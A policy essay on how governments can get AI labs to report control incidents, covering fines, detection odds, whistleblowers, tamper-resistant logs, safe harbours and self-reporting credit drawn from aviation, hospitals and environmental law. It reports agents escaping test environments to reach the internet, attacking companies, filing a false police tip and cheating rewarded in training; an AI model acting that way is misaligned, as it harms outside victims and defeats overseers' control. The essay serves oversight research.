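A government that sets the fine at $1bn still has to worry about detection, partly because labs can respond by hiding things better. Staff might discuss a finding only in person, leave it out of the incident tracker or delete the transcripts. If doubling the fine F from $150m to $300m leads a lab to take precautions that halve the chance of detection p from 30% to 15%, the expected penalty pF is still $45m and the government has gained nothing. The precautions also deprive the lab's own engineers of the records they would need to learn from the event.

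Penalties can also discourage reporting if they punish the incident as well as its concealment. Suppose the lab with F at $150m, where reporting just about pays, also faces a $200m fine for the incident itself. Reporting now costs 50 + 200 = $250m, while staying silent costs 0.3 × (150 + 200) = $105m on average, so the new fine gives the lab a strong reason to stay silent. Penalties meant to produce reports should therefore be heavy for concealment and light for the incident itself.

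A fixed maximum fine also gives a lab that has missed the deadline little reason to come forward. If the fine for reporting a month late is the same as for never reporting, the lab may as well stay silent and hope nobody finds out. A fine that rises with each week of delay avoids this, as do reduced penalties for labs that report before anyone catches them.

No one knows how strongly AI labs would react in these ways, since no government has yet imposed a large fine on one for hiding an incident. But all three problems become smaller when p is high, because a moderate fine is then enough.

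Several independent sources can raise the chance of detection considerably, even if each is weak. Suppose an employee has a 15% chance of exposing a hidden finding, a victim 10% and an outside researcher 10%. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 31%. An auditor who searches the lab's records and finds half of what the others miss would raise it to about 66%. The loss from being caught that is needed to make reporting pay would then fall from about $144m to $69m.

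### Employees

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a lab is hiding something. SB 53 forbids labs from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or company managers. Large labs must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and give each employee who uses it monthly updates on the lab's response.

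Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the law narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that a model has escaped may not qualify. Contractors, who do much of the testing and data work for labs, do not qualify.

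To be protected by SB 53, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Suppose someone at OpenAI had wanted to tell the attorney general in June 2026 that agents in training had reached the internet. California later decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, so OpenAI probably didn't break the law by not reporting the earlier events. The employee would have had to argue that those events pointed to a risk of catastrophe on the scale the law defines, and would have risked their job if a court disagreed. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it protects reports of broken laws, so it would have helped little.

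The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, covers contractors as well as employees, but it too protects only reports about breaches of the law. A legislature could close this gap by protecting anyone who works for a lab and reports a control incident or near miss to a designated office, whether or not the lab had a duty to report it.

### Logs

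A lab that keeps records can later discover incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic could search for old intrusions only because it had logged what its models did in each test, according to Fortune (2026). The logs also let it reconstruct the events in detail. It established, for example, that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

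No US law requires labs to keep such records of their tests. Voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published on 16 October recommends that labs preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs. Software can add entries to such a log, but nobody can alter the old ones without leaving a trace. This protects the record from managers who want to hide an event and from the agents themselves. The guidance advises labs to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, so a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence.

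A legal duty would need to specify how long labs must keep the logs. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, so if the rule had let labs delete transcripts after six months, the company could have deleted the only evidence before then. A one-year requirement would have covered every incident Anthropic has disclosed. Storing hundreds of millions of transcripts costs money, but labs could keep complete records for agents with access to real systems and only samples of the rest.

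Without a duty to keep records, a lab that expects lawsuits might prefer short retention periods because, as Hoefer points out, a candid record also helps plaintiffs and prosecutors. Short periods can look like routine data management. If labs had to keep records for a fixed period, deleting them early would be a violation, and an auditor could check for it without judging the content of any transcript.

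### Tracing an agent to its developer

Logs help an investigator who already knows which lab to ask, but victims often don't know. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it, and the Philadelphia police received a form with the name and contact fields left blank. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, a research lab, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumed to be linked to OpenAI. An AI lab can stay silent at little risk as long as its link to an attack is only presumed.

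One remedy is to make agents identify themselves. The federal guidance recommends that labs route agents' internet traffic through a monitored gateway. The gateway could attach a signed label to every request, naming the lab and the test run, so that a website's owner could contact the lab. If such labels had been in use, the Philadelphia police could have called Anthropic about the false tip in July, and the State Department could have asked in May why a test was filling in its forms.

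Labels work only for agents that use the approved route. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found their own way to the internet and used accounts on other companies' services, so their requests would have carried no label. A government could set up a matching service for such attacks. A victim would submit the network addresses and stolen credentials connected with an attack, and each lab would have to search its logs for them within, say, two days. OpenAI and Hugging Face made such a match in July only because OpenAI happened to have its own reason to investigate. Under a duty to search, labs would have to look even without such a reason, although the system would still fail if a lab lied about the result. Auditors could check whether labs report honestly by occasionally submitting addresses that they know a lab has used.

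### Victims and outside researchers

Outsiders have already exposed several incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that labs often disclosed the agent breakouts of 2026 weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A tip can also help a lab that is not hiding anything. In April 2026 an outsider warned Anthropic that contractors at its data suppliers had gained access to models they were not supposed to use. The access had gone undetected for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

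The federal guidance recommends that labs set up channels for reports from outsiders. These channels are useful when a lab wants to know about a problem, but outsiders need a government office to write to if the lab wants to hide it.

Victims detect incidents less reliably than these cases may suggest. The companies that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police had filed the false tip as spam. Outsiders also see only what agents do outside the lab, so p for deception or cheating in training depends almost entirely on employees and on auditors with access to the logs.

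### What the US government requires

No single federal law requires labs to report dangerous behaviour, and the bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. Since September 2026 the White House has relied on a voluntary agreement and public warnings.

The accord of 29 September is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump expected the companies to end up "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies promised to find and correct safety problems, but the accord does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline for reports (*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo).

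On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

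Five days later Anthropic told the group about the visa applications and the police tip. Officials responded the same day that AI companies must now disclose such incidents immediately, notify affected parties and deal with the incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they warned the next week that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". But the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. It asked Michael to design a reporting system. Clayton said two days later that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk (2026) reports that the group was considering mandatory reporting.

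The October statement probably did not create a legal duty. The Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator, and it announced no sanction for a lab that stays silent. A lab would therefore have to guess F, but it might guess high because Ferguson's agency can investigate companies and demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic that same month. Anthropic's disclosure came before the statement, so it is not evidence that the warning worked.

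In November the group changed its tone and urged agencies to be lenient about cyber incidents for at least 12 months, because strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Lawfare's *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* describes the leniency as relief for organisations hit by AI-powered attacks. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, presents it as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. On Lawfare's reading, the policy would have protected Hugging Face in July but not OpenAI. This narrower reading seems more likely, because Lawfare quotes the group's statement directly and CNA's account of the meeting also concerns operators of critical infrastructure that report attacks on themselves.

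The US government also has little capacity to check what labs tell it. Delo puts the annual budget of the main US testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute.

At a meeting on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The group met the six companies again on 3 December and set the first dates under the accord. By 31 December each company is to appoint its internal team and auditor and publish a timeline for its technical controls, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That description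 fits the visa applications well. None of the dates is a deadline for reporting an incident, and a company that misses them faces no penalty, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to do its work. If they run from its first meeting, they end on 12 February 2027, six weeks after the reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois begin to apply.

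## Protecting labs that report

Besides penalising silence, governments can use legal protections to make reporting cheaper. In the running example, if the penalty for concealment stays at $1m, the lab will report only when the cost of reporting falls from $50m to about $5.3m, a cut of almost 90%.

### Four protections and who pays for them

The simplest protection is confidentiality. The office that receives a report can't publish it, and journalists can't obtain it under public-records laws, which normally let anyone request government documents. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. Confidentiality helps a lab keep its customers and its technical secrets. A regulator or victim who learns of the incident in some other way can still act against the lab. But customers may keep buying from a lab without knowing about its failures, and outside researchers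 have less to study.

Lawmakers can also bar courts from using a report as evidence. A victim may still sue and prove the case with server logs or testimony, but can't show the report to a jury or force the lab to hand it over. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. This protection disadvantages victims, since a frank account of what went wrong could save them months of work.

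Immunity from fines spares a lab the regulator's penalty for the incident itself, but the lab must still compensate victims, and prosecutors can still charge it with crimes. Immunity also weakens deterrence somewhat, and a competitor that spent money on avoiding such incidents sees that a less careful lab pays no fine.

Finally, the law can send reports to a body that has no power to punish. Wei and Heim think people trust such bodies more. They add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad. Under this arrangement all offences stay punishable, but enforcement agencies lose what might have been their best source and have to find cases themselves. The United States has no such separation, because a lab that tells the Super Intelligence Force about an incident is also telling the FTC's chairman.

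These protections reduce different parts of the $50m. The split below is invented, like the total:

| Part of the cost of reporting | No protection | All four protections |
|---|---|---|
| Lost customers and investors | $20m | $2m |
| Lawsuits | $15m | $9m |
| Fines and investigations | $8m | $1m |
| Secrets reaching competitors | $4m | $1m |
| Staff time | $3m | $3m |
| Total | $50m | $16m |

The protected lab still faces a cost three times the $5.3m it would accept. Most of that cost comes from lawsuits that victims can win without the report. Even a law that abolished those lawsuits would leave a cost of $7m, so on these figures protection alone can't persuade the lab to report.

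Protection makes a moderate penalty for concealment sufficient. With a reporting cost of $16m, the loss from being caught has to exceed (16 − 5) ÷ 0.3, or about $37m, instead of $150m. A near miss or a training fault that harmed nobody may lead to no lawsuits, in which case the loss only has to exceed (7 − 5) ÷ 0.3, or about $7m. Protections are therefore most effective for warnings that can arrive before the first accident. They must apply only to labs that report, because shielding silent labs too would reduce the loss from being caught as well as the cost of reporting.

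### How aviation does it

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, and 92 people died. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) traces the first American reporting system to that crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the system in April 1975 and soon handed it to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules.

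Anyone can report an aviation safety problem to NASA, though most of the forms are written for pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and air traffic controllers. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. It also sends both kinds to the FAA, with the names left in. It removes anything that could identify the people involved from all other reports, then alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes what it has learned.

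The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports. A regulation also forbids it to use them, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. It may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar, and may formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
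2. It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned of it or should have.

The proof is a strip from the report form, which NASA stamps with the date and returns to the pilot. NASA keeps no copy, so only the pilot has a document that connects their name with the report.

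In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina describes an incident he reported to NASA's aviation safety reporting system. An overlapping radio call hid part of a controller's instruction, and he flew into restricted airspace that he thought he had permission to enter. No one was hurt, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day. He reported the incident because NASA had no interest in blaming him and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

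The system has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality. NASA staffs the system with pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and bars its analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

A similar waiver would be worth less to an AI lab than to a pilot. Justin Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, pointed out that controllers and radar operators can see what aircraft do even if nobody files a report, while the public knew nothing of the summer's AI incidents until a company chose to disclose them. A lab that hides a training fault is therefore much less likely to be caught than a pilot who stays silent, so it has less reason to want the waiver. The waiver also covers only the regulator's penalties, which are a large part of what a pilot fears but, as fines and investigations, make up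 only $8m of the lab's $50m in the table above.

The design does not always transfer to other industries. The US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI labs would be keener, since they compete harder than airlines and guard technical details that others would need in order to learn from their reports. Joining was voluntary for the railways, so a duty to report would at least solve the problem of companies that never join.

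### Denmark's change of law

Denmark combined such a duty with strong protections. Its pilots already filed reports in the 1990s, but in 1997 the country's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to disclose the reports' contents. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen, who was a director there.

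By 2000, near misses between aircraft in Denmark went unreported because people feared punishment if they were partly to blame. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes how controllers, airlines and officials explained this to a parliamentary committee, after which Parliament unanimously changed the law. From August 2001, people in aviation had to report events that might have affected safety but had not become accidents. Nobody could be prosecuted on the basis of a report they had filed. The authorities had to keep the reports confidential, and the law punishes anyone who breaches that confidentiality.

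Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the results of the first two years. Reports about flights rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds. About 24% concerned air traffic control, and many described a type of event that had previously gone unreported. The total stayed at about 3,700 a year until at least early 2007, so the increase was not a brief reaction to the new law.

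Denmark introduced the duty and the protections together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The earlier fall in reporting is better evidence for confidentiality, because it followed a forced disclosure and there was no new duty at the time. Reporting also fell in the Netherlands after a prosecution. In 1998 the pilots of a Delta airliner abandoned their take-off in Amsterdam when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, in the magazine Flight International, relays the European air traffic agency's view that the case halved reporting.

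More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, but the Danish reports did show that aircraft and vehicles were often entering runways without permission. The authority began a campaign against this in autumn 2002. In private flying, these incidents rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The rise may be partly due to people reporting more often after the campaign drew attention to the problem. The later fall suggests that the campaign worked, although the figures come from the authority that ran it and are not adjusted for how much people flew.

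Denmark kept the reports secret, but the authority shares their lessons in an anonymised summary every year. From 2004 the summary also included the authority's analysis and the action it had taken. Anonymity will be harder to achieve for AI, because Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders, while there are so few AI labs that engineers could often guess which one had written a report.

### Hospitals and the candid analysis

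The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 limits what courts may see. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organisation, a specialist body listed by the federal health department. The analysis then becomes "patient safety work product". A patient who sues generally can't obtain it, and the organisation must keep it confidential.

The court can still obtain the patient's medical record, the bills and other original records. If a surgeon operated on the wrong knee, the patient can prove it from the record but may never see the hospital's discussion of why nobody checked. The Act does not waive fines or excuse poor care. It also allows the protected material to be disclosed in some criminal cases, after a judge has examined it in private.

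Unlike the Danish law, the Act does not require hospitals to use the protected channel. A hospital can also choose what to send through it, which gives its lawyers a reason to put the most revealing documents there. AI labs would have the same incentive. A lab might ask its engineers to discuss an escape only in messages addressed to the protected body, to avoid creating an ordinary record of their conclusions. A law for labs would need to list the records that can never become confidential, including agents' transcripts, training settings, monitoring alarms and the decisions staff took in response.

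### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Labs in the United States already have some protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or one another. An indicator might be the network address an attacker used or a description of a software flaw, and a defensive measure might be a rule that blocks the attack.

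Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the protections that CISA 2015 gives companies. The law shields them from liability for monitoring their own systems for threats and for disclosing personal information connected with a threat. It also contains an antitrust exemption and exempts shared information from public-records requests. Companies do not give up trade secrets or legal privilege by sharing, and federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

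The Act probably covers only some information about a model's own misbehaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face could have shared the attackers' addresses and methods under the Act, even though the attackers turned out to be AI agents. OpenAI could probably have shared the previously unknown software flaw that its agents exploited, because the flaw threatened other companies' systems regardless of who exploited it. But the findings that training had rewarded cheating and that staff had dismissed an alarm do not describe a threat to a computer system in the same way. These may have been the most useful findings for other labs, and a cautious lawyer would assume that the Act does not cover them. The Act also protects only the sharing of information, so it would not have shielded OpenAI from a lawsuit over the attack itself.

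The law may not last. It was due to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) describes how Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again briefly, and then extended it to 30 September. Another stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that a longer renewal has bipartisan support but that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held it up over free speech concerns.

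As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not renewed the Act beyond 11 December. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The bill would also define AI and address its use in cybersecurity, which is a separate issue from AI that misbehaves. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Negotiators had yet to release a text, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). Some lawmakers responsible for spending oppose combining the defence bill with government funding, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), and others fear that the defence bill will fail for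 the first time in decades.

Repeated short extensions weaken this sort of protection, because a lab has to decide today whether to write a frank report that a plaintiff may request in three years. An AI safe harbour can have an end date, but it should say that reports made before that date stay protected.

### A safe harbour for AI labs

GovAI recommended in September 2026 that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already suggested protecting labs from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published earlier in 2026, describes a narrower arrangement, modelled on existing rules for companies that find their own violations. A lab would receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it found the problem through systematic audits, disclosed it promptly and corrected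 it. Cases of bad faith and some serious cases would not qualify.

A workable pilot could combine that narrower arrangement with features of the aviation and hospital laws. It would cover near misses, faults in training, and control incidents that killed or seriously injured nobody. The lab would have to meet five conditions:

1. **Prompt.** The lab sends a short notice within 72 hours of having reason to believe that the event happened, and a full account within 60 days.
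2. **Complete.** The account includes everything the lab knows about the cause, including earlier warnings, and the lab corrects it as it learns more.
3. **Evidence kept.** The lab preserves the transcripts, training records, alarms and staff messages connected with the event.
4. **Victims told.** The lab tells every outside organisation it can identify what its model did to them, within the same 72 hours.
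5. **No recklessness.** The lab did not knowingly run a serious risk, for instance by continuing a test after learning that agents had escaped from it.

In return for reporting, the lab would pay no fine for the incident. The body receiving the report would keep it confidential and publish only the general lessons. Neither regulators nor private plaintiffs could use the report as evidence. Victims could still claim compensation, prosecutors could bring criminal charges, and the government could order a lab to stop using a dangerous model.

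If the clock for the first condition started when a lab should have known of the event, as it does for pilots, a lab that found an old intrusion might think it had already lost its protection and hide the discovery. One solution is to start the clock when the lab actually discovers the event, as long as it has carried out the searches the law requires. If a lab skips a search, the clock would start on the date that search was due.

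Protection also depends on who receives the reports. The government testing centre CAISI is an obvious American candidate because it does not issue fines, but it would need a larger budget and a legal guarantee that the FTC could not demand its files. An industry body would be quicker to set up. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed an exchange for AI security findings that governments could observe but not control. Accascina objects that the proposal has no equivalent of NASA, which collects confidential safety reports in aviation. He argues that the organisation whose model failed should be able to correct errors in a published lesson but should not decide alone whether publication is safe.

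### A careful lab and a careless one

Suppose two labs each have an agent that gets out of its test environment and deletes records at a small company, which spends $2m restoring them. The careful lab had checked its network before the test, was running monitors and had received no earlier warning. It finds the intrusion in a routine search, reports it two days later, tells the company and saves the logs. It pays no fine and its report isn't used in court, but it still owes the company the $2m.

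The careless lab's monitors had twice shown agents reaching the internet, and managers had let the test continue. The lab learns of the damage when the company complains, and reports it the next day. It should still pay the fine despite reporting promptly, because letting the test continue counts as reckless.

It is less clear whether regulators should be able to use the careless lab's own report against it. If they could, any lab that feared being called reckless would have a reason to send no report, or to leave out the earlier alarms, which other labs most need to hear about. It would be better to withdraw only the immunity from fines and keep an honest report confidential. Regulators would then need to prove recklessness from the alarm records, which the lab had to preserve.

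With the invented figures above, reporting would cost a lab that expected to lose its immunity $16m plus the $7m that immunity had saved it, or $23m. The lab would gain from reporting only if the loss from being caught exceeded (23 − 5) ÷ 0.3 = $60m. A smaller fine for labs that come forward can narrow this gap. A lab that destroyed logs or deliberately left out facts should lose every protection, since other labs can't learn from a false report.

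OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 falls between the two examples. It announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after matching the stolen credentials, which would have met the 72-hour limit if that period began with the match. But the earlier warnings had not reached the leaders who let testing resume. If the law treated what one team knew as known to the whole company, OpenAI could well have lost its immunity. If only the decision-makers' knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by keeping its teams from sharing information.

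### What victims can still prove

Safe harbours may keep victims from getting evidence they need. If an AI agent deletes a small company's records, the company can't see inside the lab, and the lab's report may be the only clear explanation of what happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other rules on labs. On that view, a lab that could avoid liability by filing a report would have less reason to prevent accidents.

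The draft answers much of this by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. If a lab writes "our monitor raised an alarm on 3 May and we ignored it", the victim can't use that sentence. But the victim can still obtain the alarm itself, the messages staff sent about it and the agent's transcript, and can question the engineers under oath. Attaching a document to the report does not make the document confidential. For the same reason, the law should not apply aviation's ban on using information derived from a report to private lawsuits. A lab could otherwise argue that every later piece of evidence came from its report, and that would be hard to disprove.

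The notice to victims should identify the test run, the dates and the relevant transcripts, and tell the victim how to request them. Without these details, victims would struggle to find the evidence in a lab's records. Even Anthropic missed one of its own intrusions in its first search. With the details, a victim could establish what the model did. Proving that the lab was negligent would still be harder without the lab's report, and victims would bear that disadvantage for the sake of warnings that mostly benefit other people.

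Victims might be worse off without any safe harbour. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies keep fewer records when they fear that plaintiffs will use them. If labs did the same, they would not write the reports that victims have a right to demand, and they would delete the logs. Under the draft, a lab must keep the logs to qualify for the safe harbour.

Labs could still hide the facts by settling out of court. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. The safe harbour could exclude any lab whose settlement stops a victim from telling the authorities or other labs what happened.

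## Rewarding labs that report

Legal protections make reporting cheaper, but in the running example the protected lab still faces a cost of $16m, about $10.7m more than it would accept. A government can close this gap by offering labs something in return for a report, such as a smaller fine, money or priority for public contracts.

### A smaller penalty for labs that come forward

Self-reporting credit is a smaller penalty for an offender who reports before being caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how small the penalty should be. In their model, inspectors examine a silent offender with probability p and then impose a sanction s, so a silent offender faces an expected sanction of ps. An offender who confesses receives a certain sanction r and faces no inspection. Offenders therefore confess only if r is no higher than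 ps.

If p is 0.3 and s is $150m, silence costs $45m on average, so a company will confess if confessing costs no more than that. Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting r at exactly that limit, because a lower penalty weakens deterrence. A company that could save $40m by skipping a safety measure has no reason to skip it if the offence costs $45m either way. If confessing cost only $20m, the company could skip the measure, confess and end up $20m better off.

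The government also saves money, because it doesn't have to inspect companies that confess. Inspecting 30% of 100 companies takes 30 inspections. If 20 of the 100 broke a rule and all 20 confess, inspecting 30% of the other 80 takes only 24.

In this model the sanction is all that an offender loses by confessing. An AI lab also loses customers and faces lawsuits, so its fine has to be lower. If r is the fine a lab pays on top of its other reporting costs, the lab reports when:

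r < pF + b − c

With F at $150m and no legal protections, the right side is 45 + 5 − 50 = 0, so the government can't fine a reporting lab at all. With all four protections, c falls to $16m and the government can fine the lab up to $34m. But if F is only $1m, as in the base case, waiving the whole fine achieves almost nothing, because the lab expected to lose just $0.3m by staying silent.

### The environmental agency's audit policy

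The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered this kind of credit since 1995. Its penalties usually have two parts, one for the severity of the violation and one that takes back the money a company saved by breaking the law. According to the EPA, a company escapes the whole severity part if it meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through an audit or a compliance system.
2. The law did not already require the check that found the violation.
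3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found out.
5. It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
6. It takes steps to stop the violation happening again.
7. It had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, and no pattern of them across its sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or agreement.
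9. It cooperates with the agency.

A company that misses only the first condition still gets 75% off. In either case, the EPA can take back any money the company saved through the violation, so the company doesn't profit from it. The agency also does not recommend criminal prosecution for companies that qualify, and it does not routinely ask for their audit reports, since such requests could make companies afraid to carry out audits.

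The second condition would work badly for AI labs if the law required them to search their transcripts, because a lab that found an intrusion in a required search would get no credit. The EPA's definition of discovery would work well, because the 21 days begin when any employee or agent has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred. Some OpenAI staff knew by late May 2026 that agents had reached the internet. Under a law that covered such events, the company would have had to report by about 21 June to earn the credit, almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

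A 75% reduction would also help with the careless lab from the earlier example, which loses its immunity and so faces another $7m in fines. The credit would cut those fines to $1.75m. Reporting would then be worthwhile for the lab if being caught would cost it more than (17.75 − 5) ÷ 0.3, or about $43m, down from $60m.

### Which companies confessed, and to what

National Law Review reports that more than 10,000 organisations have used the audit policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 sites. About 55% of the violations fell under EPCRA, a law that requires companies to tell the authorities and the public about hazardous chemicals.

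Short and Toffel's *Turning Themselves In* found that sites were more likely to report their own violations if the authorities had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger sites also reported more. State laws that gave immunity seemed to help somewhat, but laws that kept audit documents out of court made no detectable difference. Other research on the policy found no effect from inspections, so that link is less certain. If it holds, credit alone will attract few reports from AI labs in the United States, where nobody regularly inspects them.

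*Big field, small potatoes* compared the violations that companies confessed to the EPA with those that the agency's own enforcement uncovered. The confessed violations were typically minor by comparison, and were more often paperwork failures than illegal emissions. A similar scheme for labs might produce many reports of late documents but few of deceptive models.

Regulators may also reward a company for confessing by inspecting it less afterwards. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied sites covered by the US air pollution law. Sites that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators gave them an "inspection holiday". Both effects appeared only at sites with clean records. *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007) also found fewer later inspections under the hazardous waste rules, but there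 the sites with poor records benefited more. This second pattern would be dangerous for AI labs, because a lab whose models had escaped several times could confess to something minor to reduce scrutiny of its next training run.

### What the Justice Department has offered

The US Justice Department has not offered labs a fixed discount for reporting. The law firm Bracewell lists the six jobs of the department's AI task force, and none is to set up a self-reporting scheme. But Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's co-chairs, wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

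The guidance of 3 December comes closer to rewarding labs that report. The Department of Justice (2026) said the guidance would make its assessment of companies more predictable. According to the guidance, timely repair and self-reporting "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A prosecutor could therefore treat a lab more leniently for reporting, but the lab can't calculate in advance by how much. Under the guidance, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself make a company criminally liable, so for most control incidents prosecutors may have little punishment to reduce.

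Labs that do commit a crime can already use the department's general policy. Bracewell's *Under Five Months Left* (2026) explains that prosecutors decline to charge a company that discloses its own misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. In October the department began letting healthcare companies make one disclosure and receive credit from both the prosecutors and the health department's inspector general. A lab that reports an incident has no assurance of credit from the FTC or the state attorneys general, who may be the authorities it fears most.

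The department has also rewarded late disclosure. In October it agreed not to prosecute Extreme Networks, whose Russian subsidiary had sold equipment to a weapons manufacturer, although it considered the company's disclosure too late for full credit. The company paid a penalty of about $976,000, according to Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ’s First “Near-Miss” NPA* (2026). Similar partial credit would give a lab that missed its reporting deadline a reason to come forward anyway.

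### The price of a cash reward

A government could also pay labs for reports. In the base case, a report costs the lab $50m, brings it $5m and saves it an expected penalty of $0.3m. The reward would have to be 50 − 5 − 0.3 = $44.7m per report. Protections and penalties reduce that figure considerably:

| Lab's position | Reward needed if discovery costs the lab $1m | Reward needed if discovery costs it $30m |
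|---|---|---|
| No legal protections | $44.7m | $36m |
| All four protections | $10.7m | $2m |
| All four protections, near miss with no lawsuits | $1.7m | None |

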